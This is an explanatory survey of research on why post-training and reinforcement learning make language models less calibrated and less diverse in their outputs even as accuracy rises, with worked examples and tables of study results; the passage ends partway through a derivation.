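# Loss of calibration and output entropy after reinforcement learning despite higher task competence

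## What do calibration, output entropy and a world model mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. Developers show the model example answers, collect people's preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

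Post-training generally improves a model's performance on tasks but makes its probabilities less accurate. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models the four-option questions of MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. Llama 3.1 8B went from 62.8% right to 69.1% right, while the typical gap between its probabilities and the real frequency of correct answers grew from 0.066 to 0.167. The other five models also answered more questions correctly and had larger gaps. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot by itself show that reinforcement learning is the cause. Outputs also tend to become less varied. It is puzzling that the probabilities get worse, because a model that is right more often would seem to have more information about the questions,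 and probabilities are one way to express that information.

### Why next-token prediction favours honest probabilities

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) illustrates the pretraining task with the words "The food was". The model must spread 100% of probability over everything that could come next: some for "delicious", some for "expensive", some for "bland". Training then looks at the token that really followed and charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The average charge is the cross-entropy loss,

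$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of text and $\hat p$ the model's.

Suppose that after some stretch of text the word "rain" follows 70% of the time and something else 30%. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits per prediction, using base-2 logarithms. At 90% the loss rises to 1.10 bits, and at 99% to 2.00 bits, because the loss is so large in the 30% of cases where something else follows. In general, if $p$ is the true distribution and $\hat p$ is the model's, the average loss is $\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$. The term $H(p)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only when the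 two are equal. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property strictly proper, which *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines to mean that the expected score is best only when the forecast is the true distribution.

No real network reaches that optimum, so the argument needs a weaker assumption. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a model is right only 60% of the time on the questions where it is 70% confident, lowering the probability of its top answer on just those questions would reduce the loss. A long training run should find such a simple improvement.

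Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, express the same idea as a short calculation. They take the set $A$ of all strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The total probability of these strings is $\hat p(A)$ under the model, and their actual share of text is $p(A)$. They then multiply the model's probability for each string in $A$ by a factor $s$ and renormalise. At $s=1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If the two totals differ, raising or lowering $s$ slightly reduces the loss, so any network flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with the totals close together.

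This guarantee covers only one threshold at a time, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows nothing of the language and treats all strings as equally likely also passes the test. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but provides very little information about that day's weather.

### Post-training, policies and the KL anchor

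Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the model still minimizes its expected loss by matching its probabilities to the distribution of the training data, which now consists of example answers instead of pretraining text.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct or whether a program passes its tests. GRPO,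 a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a map from the history of an interaction to a distribution over actions. A language model fits this definition if each token counts as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far count as the history. In pretraining, the model's next-token probabilities are a forecast of what someone else will write, while in reinforcement learning they are a rule for choosing what to write. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) stresses that the reinforcement-learning objective is therefore expected reward, with no term that requires the probabilities to match any frequency in data.

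Many training set-ups add a restraint, the KL anchor. The model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ the policy under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model (often the one from which training started) and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive in a few lines: $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Reward tilts the reference distribution and does nothing else. If the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the optimum keeps them at three to one for every positive $\beta$. Many developers do without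 the anchor, however. Most current recipes set $\beta$ to zero, according to Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Calibration describes a large set of answers and has no meaning for a single one. It is also separate from accuracy, since a model that is right only 70% of the time is still perfectly calibrated if it always reports 70% confidence.

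The result of a calibration test can depend on how the model's confidence is measured. The probability of a token works when a single letter (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. It works poorly for free-form answers, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and use the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Another method is to ask the model about its answer and use either the percentage it writes or the probability it gives to the word "true". These measures can disagree, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, ask that any evaluation state which one it tests.

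The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Say a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

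ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, and a model can bring it to zero with confidences that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the example, 130 of the 200 answers are right, so reporting 65% every time would give an ECE of zero. The Brier score is harder to game. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability that its answer is right.

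The remaining quantity is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Here are the same 200 answers with three different ways of assigning confidence to them:

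| Confidence on the two groups | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.2450 | 0.555 |
| 65% and 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.500 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.2250 | 0.555 |

The overconfident row and the honest 70/60 row have the same discrimination because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The flat 65% row has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives it as a calibration term, minus a refinement term that is larger for more informative forecasts, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the data. For the overconfident row, this is 0.0200 − 0.0025 + 0.2275.

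A model can lose calibration and keep its discrimination, and something close to this happens in practice. Xie and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google that has been through post-training, answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark and then say yes or no to whether each answer was correct. It got 53% of the questions right. Its ECE was 0.411, which is very bad and made its confidences useless as percentages, but its AUROC of 0.775 shows that they were still fairly good for sorting correct answers from incorrect ones. The damage may not always be this mild. In the MMLU comparison, Llama's Brier score, which partly measures discrimination, also worsened, from 0.171 to 0.201.

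### Output entropy and variety

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely options have 2 bits, a 90/10 split has 0.47 and a certainty has none. Token entropy is the entropy of a language model's next-token distribution. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines policy entropy as the average token entropy over text that the model itself generates. Papers in this field mostly use natural logarithms, and multiplying their figures by 1.44 converts them to bits.

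A model can have low entropy without being overconfident. If it puts 99% on one answer and is right 99% of the time, its entropy is very low and it is well calibrated. Entropy should fall when training has taught the model the answer. Detecting overconfidence requires comparing the model's probabilities with how often it is right.

Token entropy is also a poor measure of semantic diversity, which is how many different meanings or solutions a model produces when given the same prompt many times. Suppose a model picks between two quite different proofs on its first token, with equal probability, and then writes 500 tokens with no further randomness. Its average token entropy is about 0.002 bits, even though it has two strategies. A model that endlessly rewords a single proof would have far higher token entropy but less semantic diversity.

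Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. They measured both by sampling 32 answers per question on mathematics benchmarks. ProRL, a small reasoning model trained with RLVR for an unusually long time, scored 65.4%, up from 54.5% for its starting model. Its token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, meaning its next-token predictions were more spread out, while its answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning its final answers varied less. Part of that fall is expected when accuracy improves on questions with one correct answer, because more of the samples give that answer.

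Nicolicioiu and colleagues also measure variety by what they call functional diversity. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A steep rise as $k$ grows means that extra attempts are producing new solutions, while a flat curve means that the model is repeating itself. On science questions, they compared GRPO with a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Models trained with the second method had higher token entropy but flatter pass@k curves, so token entropy alone would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order for functional diversity.

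### What the probabilities are about

A probability is always a probability of something, and discussions of what post-training destroys often slide between three subjects.

A language model's probabilities can describe which text people write. Pretraining teaches the model to predict this, and the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which can be read as an effective number of equally likely options. A perfect predictor of text would reproduce common mistakes at the rate at which people make them. If a third of the documents in some genre named Sydney as the capital of Australia, it would give Sydney a probability of one third in that genre.

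Calibration can also concern whether the model's own answer is right. On a multiple-choice exam this is nearly the same as predicting text, since the letter after "Answer:" in published exams is normally the correct one. That must be part of why base models look so well calibrated on such tests. With free-form answers, predicting the text and predicting whether the answer is right are different tasks. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration then also requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning.

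Last, a probability can be about what an action will cause. When an agent operating a web browser presses "Pay", there may be a 97% chance of a receipt and a 3% chance of an error page. These are transition probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Zhu distinguishes a model of the dynamics, which gives probabilities of an action's results, from a policy, which gives probabilities of the actions themselves. Both can be conditional distributions of a single joint distribution over actions and observations, so one network may contain both. Text contains many descriptions of what people did and what happened next, which gives a language model at least some material for learning about consequences.

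Researchers use the term "world model" in more than one sense. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) use "world modeling" to mean the ability to predict what comes next in arbitrary documents, and they report that RLHF models partly lose this ability. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term to mean an approximation $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities with bounded error, $|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$. They explicitly exclude another use of the term, which refers to a network's internal representation of the current state alone. In October 2026, Zhu still described the meaning as "surprisingly ambiguous".

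Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with low regret (a success rate close to the best achievable) on a rich enough set of goals must contain a world model in their sense. This does not appear to contradict the headline claim that RLHF models lose their world modeling, because that claim uses the term for predicting text. A model may get worse at continuing arbitrary web pages and still have excellent estimates of what its own actions will do. It is safest to reserve "world model" for transition probabilities and to call predicting text "text prediction".

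### Three possible fates of the old probabilities

Li, Shi and colleagues asked in 2024 whether RLHF had removed the base model's ability or left it in the weights but unused in the output. Li, Zheng and colleagues have since divided these possibilities more finely. They start from the belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states of the world given everything observed so far. Training to predict text favors keeping every distinction in the belief state that affects what comes next. A reward may depend on only some of those distinctions, and what happens to the others is an open question.

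Suppose a base model is 60% confident on one kind of question and 90% confident on another, and its answers are right that often. After reinforcement learning, it answers both kinds with near certainty. The distinction between them may have been *erased*, so that the network's internal activity no longer differs between the two kinds. It may have been *rerouted*, so that the activity still differs but the difference no longer affects the output. Or it may have been *rescaled*, so that the difference still affects the output but makes up a smaller share of the activity. The model's confidence might then be 97% on one kind and 99.5% on the other. That gap is easy to miss, but in log-odds it is almost the same as the original.

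How to recover the old probabilities depends on which of these changes occurred. In the rescaled example, applying a fixed conversion formula to the outputs would recover them. A rerouted distinction no longer shows in the output, so one would have to read it from the network's internals. The network would have to relearn an erased distinction. A single network may contain all three changes, since each distinction can change in a different way.

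## How much calibration and diversity do models lose, and at which stage of training?

The best-known measurement of the loss of calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On a subset of the MMLU exam questions, the pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, so its probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large. OpenAI gave almost no details of the training, so outsiders could not work out which stage caused the increase. Researchers can study open models more closely because anyone can download the weights from before and after post-training, and sometimes from the stages in between.

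### Six open models before and after post-training

For their MMLU comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They gave the base and post-trained ("instruct") versions of each model the same plain exam-style prompt. They then asked the instruct version the question again inside its chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the assistant's replies.

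| Model | Accuracy, base → instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct, plain prompt | ECE, instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
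| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, changing only the weights raised ECE by 0.131, and adding the chat template raised it by a further 0.027. The weight change therefore accounts for about five sixths of the total increase.

A model that is completely certain of every answer it picks has an ECE equal to its error rate, which is the highest ECE that overconfidence can produce. Gemma 3 4B is about at this maximum, since it gets 42% of the questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.421. Gemma 3 27B is at 96% of its maximum, the two Qwen models are between 80% and 90%, and both Llama models are a little over half. The larger Llama has a lower ECE than the smaller one mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. The model family, and presumably the developer's training recipe, seems to matter more than size.

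The researchers also asked models directly for their confidence in each of the four options, shown one at a time. They recorded the probability the model gave to the word "true", a percentage it wrote, or its choice on a seven-step scale running from "very low" to "very high". With the chat template, the instruct version had a higher ECE than the base version for all six models and all three methods. The base models' good calibration on probabilities did not always extend to the confidence they wrote, though. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.043 on the probability of "true" and 0.521 on written percentages.

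Another experiment changed only where the question and answer appeared in the conversation. Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's message than when it appeared in the user's, which the researchers call ownership bias. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for written percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, and the model would not have picked at least some of them, so the bias must come largely from labelling the answer as the assistant's. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the overconfidence without retraining, so part of it depends on how the model is asked.

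### When calibration over meanings should appear

Nakkiran and colleagues worked out when a base model should be calibrated over the meanings of free-form answers as well as over multiple-choice letters. A function $B$ sorts every possible answer into a class, so that all the ways of answering "Paris" are in the same class. The model's confidence is the total probability of the strings in its most likely class. A tilt multiplies the probability of every string in that class by the same factor and renormalises. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, the best tilt lowers its loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes of $B$ exactly when no tilt whose strength depends only on the model's confidence can lower its loss.

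A language model would have to apply the tilt one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers slightly less likely overall, it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, which requires estimating how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the tilted probabilities if the model had such an estimate at every point in the answer. It is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that pretraining finds improvements this easy.

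The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but that calibration can fail in two cases. It can fail after training on an objective other than cross-entropy, as in RLHF, RLVR and DPO. It can also fail when a model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought), because the model cannot predict where the reasoning will lead.

More than 650 experiments tested these predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made no clear difference. Many instruct models were overconfident. Base models that used chain-of-thought were underconfident on mathematics. On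 GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up far less than 100% of the samples. Chain-of-thought can therefore harm this kind of calibration even without reinforcement learning.

They also tested the mechanism by training small add-ons to several Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Where the add-on could learn this easily, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

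The evidence about reinforcement learning is thinner. Instruct models have usually been through several kinds of training, and only one comparison separates their effects. It tests Mistral 7B as a base model, after SFT, and after SFT plus DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This is good evidence that preference training harms calibration, but it doesn't test reinforcement learning from rewards, because DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and never samples answers to score them.

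### Results that point the other way

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions raised the expected calibration error of the 7B version of LLaMA, and that in most runs more epochs raised it further. Three epochs of RLHF after that made no significant difference.

Two features of the RLHF run weaken that null result. The run started from the version that SFT had damaged most, so there was less calibration left to lose. It also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The same study found that LoRA prevented much of the harm from SFT, so it may have protected the model during RLHF too.

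SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the damage it does probably comes from the data. A model that fits a narrow set of replies may not stay calibrated on exam questions. The most harmful dataset, Alpaca, consists of examples that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, and the fine-tuned model trained on them for three epochs. A more varied dataset written by volunteers did less damage.

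Reinforcement learning does not always worsen calibration in reasoning models. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked models to state their confidence along with their answers. They compared instruct models, models trained by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, and the same SFT models after reinforcement learning. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the 14B instruct model had an ECE of 0.760, the SFT model 0.342 and the reinforcement-trained model 0.222. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the reinforcement-trained model had a lower ECE than its SFT parent in all twelve comparisons.

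Some of the drop in ECE comes from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The three 14B models got 11%, 47% and 58% of the AIME problems right, which implies average confidences of about 87%, 81% and 80%. Their confidence stayed roughly the same while their accuracy rose. In the 32B pair, reinforcement learning lowered AIME accuracy from 65.7% to 51.3%, but the implied confidence fell further, from about 90% to 70%. AUROC also rose from 0.813 to 0.928, so the 32B model's written confidence did become more informative.

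On factual questions, reasoning training worsened calibration and made the model decline to answer less often, and most of this harm came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Across two factual benchmarks, the 14B instruct model declined 1,136 questions, while its SFT counterpart declined 102 and the reinforcement-trained version declined 103. On SimpleQA, one of the two benchmarks, the expected calibration error was 0.625 for the instruct model, 0.719 for the SFT model and 0.705 for the reinforcement-trained model.

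Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the ranking of training methods depends on when one measures confidence, meaning how sharply peaked the next-token distribution is. They trained three copies of one 7B instruct model on the same problems. The first imitated a teacher's correct solutions (SFT), and the second learned by GRPO from whether its final answers were right. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the solutions and the teacher's probabilities guide every token.

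Before reasoning, the reinforcement-trained copy was the worst at separating problems it would solve from problems it would fail, with an average AUROC of 0.320, compared with 0.526 for the SFT copy, 0.644 for the distilled copy and 0.594 for the starting model. After reasoning, it was the best, and limiting a majority vote over many sampled solutions to the most confident tenth raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% for the SFT copy and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled copy.

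An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than guessing, but the model's early confidence still carries information. The model was systematically more confident on the problems it went on to fail, in all four benchmarks, and reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than any of the other copies. Li, Du and colleagues call the early confidence uninformative, which seems too strong. However, some of the benchmarks are small (AIME has 30 problems a year), so the individual figures are noisy.

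### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears when one looks at what each study compared.

| Study | What counts as confidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Probability of the answer letter | Base → all of post-training | ECE up in all six models |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Share of samples with the same meaning | SFT → DPO | Calibration worse |
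| Zhu and colleagues | Next-token probability | SFT → RLHF with LoRA | No significant change |
| Zeng and colleagues | Confidence the model writes | Reasoning SFT → RL | ECE down |
| Li, Du and colleagues | Sharpness of the next-token distribution | Instruct → RLVR | Discrimination worse before reasoning, better after |

The studies that find large losses start from a base model. Those that find little harm, or an improvement, start from a model that SFT or a full round of post-training had already changed, so the results could all be correct.

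The measures differ just as much. A base model's token probabilities can be very well calibrated even when the percentages it writes are very poorly calibrated. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve written confidence and still leave its error far above that of a base model's token probabilities. The last row of the table covers only discrimination, which can be good even when ECE is very high.

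The only real disagreement left is over how much SFT harms calibration. The Mistral comparison suggests little harm, while the LLaMA experiments suggest a lot. A plausible explanation is that the training data differed in breadth, and work on diversity supports this.

### Diversity, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, a 7B model whose developers released the weights after every stage. Three lineages start from the same base model. Think learns to reason at length before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, removed any reasoning text and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. These are the changes as a percentage of the base model's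 diversity:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The figure for RL-Zero is a mean, and the median is 94%. In both of the other lineages, SFT caused the largest loss of diversity. Think's SFT data came from two teacher models. Instruct's SFT started from the weights that Think's SFT had produced, but used data from a wider range of sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The loss is therefore partly reversible with broader data. Turning off reasoning in the Think models did not restore diversity, so the loss is not just a side effect of the reasoning format.

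The loss of diversity is easy to miss when reading the outputs because the wording can become more varied even as the meanings become more alike. On a story-writing task, Think's score for lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judges still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost diversity was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, about 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions and 57–64% on mathematics, but only 38% on one programming benchmark (MBPP) and less than 10% on another (HumanEval). By this measure, nearly all the diversity lost on HumanEval had been among wrong programs.

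The RL-Zero models may have kept most of their diversity because training barely changed their accuracy. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% right per attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and Think 93%. The kind of reward also mattered. Models trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of their diversity, and those trained on code kept 88%. Reinforcement learning could greatly reduce diversity when it had one dominant correct answer to reinforce. In the Instruct lineage, the reinforcement-learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, more than any other stage except SFT.

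### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Variety also affects pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

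*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement-trained models did better than their base models on the first attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

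A model can guess a numerical answer correctly if it tries 256 times, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes the base model's existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones. However, they used only two AIME problems to test whether the base model could have produced the trained model's solutions, which is very little evidence for such a broad claim.

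Later work disputes both the measurement and the conclusion. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that guessing is still a serious problem at large $k$ when answers are numbers, and proposes counting a problem as solved only if some minimum share of attempts is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also finds that base models catch up under ordinary pass@k. It then uses another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and argues from this stricter count that reinforcement learning does favour correct reasoning.

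According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), most crossovers reported with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer are not statistically established. A token limit can distort the comparison by cutting off one model's answers more often than the other's. Yue and colleagues used a limit of 16,384 tokens for their main tests. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, the crossover was real for two 1.5B models and absent for two 7B models. Among problems that were equally hard for the base model, the trained models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a minority, while others became several times easier.

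The total number of problems a model can solve can therefore stay flat while many individual problems are gained and lost. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, so reinforcement learning did extend what the model could do, but a larger number became unsolvable as training continued. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses should occur on problems the base model can solve but rarely does. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model must overtake the trained model at large $k$ if the losses reach far enough into the hardest problems, but need not otherwise. That would reconcile the results of Yue and colleagues with those for ProRL, whose developers reported that longer training kept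 the trained model ahead.

The average effect of standard RLVR on pass@256 looks small. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Their own method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, but it also adds a few worked solutions from a teacher to each round of training. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher can extend the range of problems a model can solve, so this gain is not evidence that reward alone can do so.

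Models also lose diversity on problems they have not solved during training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared all the answers a model produced during reinforcement learning with the same number of samples from the starting model. The model in training solved problems faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. It had also tried fewer different answers on the problems that were still unsolved. This is surprising because failed attempts all get the same score, so GRPO does not favor any answer over another on those problems. Song and colleagues infer that the narrowing on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones through shared weights. The two sets of unsolved problems were not identical, which could account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

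### How much of the loss is due to reinforcement learning?

Olmo 3 allows a rough division of the diversity loss by training stage. Reinforcement learning accounts for 5 of the 66 points that Instruct lost, while in Think it restored 4 points. These shares depend on the order of training, because a late stage can only remove the diversity that earlier stages have left. RL-Zero avoids that problem and shows a 7% loss, but after only light reinforcement learning. A fair estimate is that reinforcement learning from checkable rewards caused less than a tenth of the average loss of diversity in the full Olmo lineages, and much more on the narrow tasks where it had one dominant answer to reward. This estimate should not be extended to companies that train with far more reinforcement learning.

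No such division exists for calibration. The largest increases in ECE, including GPT-4's, span all of post-training. Comparisons that isolate a later stage suggest that DPO harms calibration, RLHF with LoRA has no clear effect, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks improves the calibration of written confidence. The evidence for preference training and narrow SFT data as causes of miscalibration is stronger than for RLVR, although the DPO result comes from a single model lineage. Theory gives good reason to expect rewards to make a model overconfident, but these studies haven't measured how large that effect is when training starts from a calibrated base model. The RL-Zero weights are public, so someone could run the 50-sample test of Nakkiran and colleagues on them, ideally after training the model further until its accuracy matches Think's.

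## Why does training for reward make outputs more certain?

Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, A and B. A is right 60% of the time, B is right 40% of the time, and the model's estimates match those frequencies. If the model gives each answer in proportion to its estimates, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time.

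Suppose A is the right answer 60% of the time and B the other 40%. A model that answers A with probability $x$ then has a success rate of $0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$. This rises linearly with $x$, so training for success pushes $x$ to 1, whereas the logarithmic loss used in pretraining is lowest at $x = 0.6$. As $x$ moves from 0.6 to 1, the entropy of the output falls from 0.97 bits to 0. If the probability of A is read as the model's confidence, that confidence is now 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore rises from 0 to 0.40, even though the model's internal estimate of how often A is right has not changed.

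Training can therefore raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge. Such gains are limited, and here the score cannot exceed 60% unless the model learns to distinguish the questions where A is right from those where B is. When the answer is a single token, a user could get the same eight points without training by always taking the model's most probable token.

### What a KL anchor changes

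The example has no KL anchor. To add one, let $q(y)$ be the expected reward of answer $y$ given what the model can tell about the question, so that $q(A)=0.6$ and $q(B)=0.4$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the anchored objective, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. The optimum given earlier was the reference tilted towards high rewards,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta},$$

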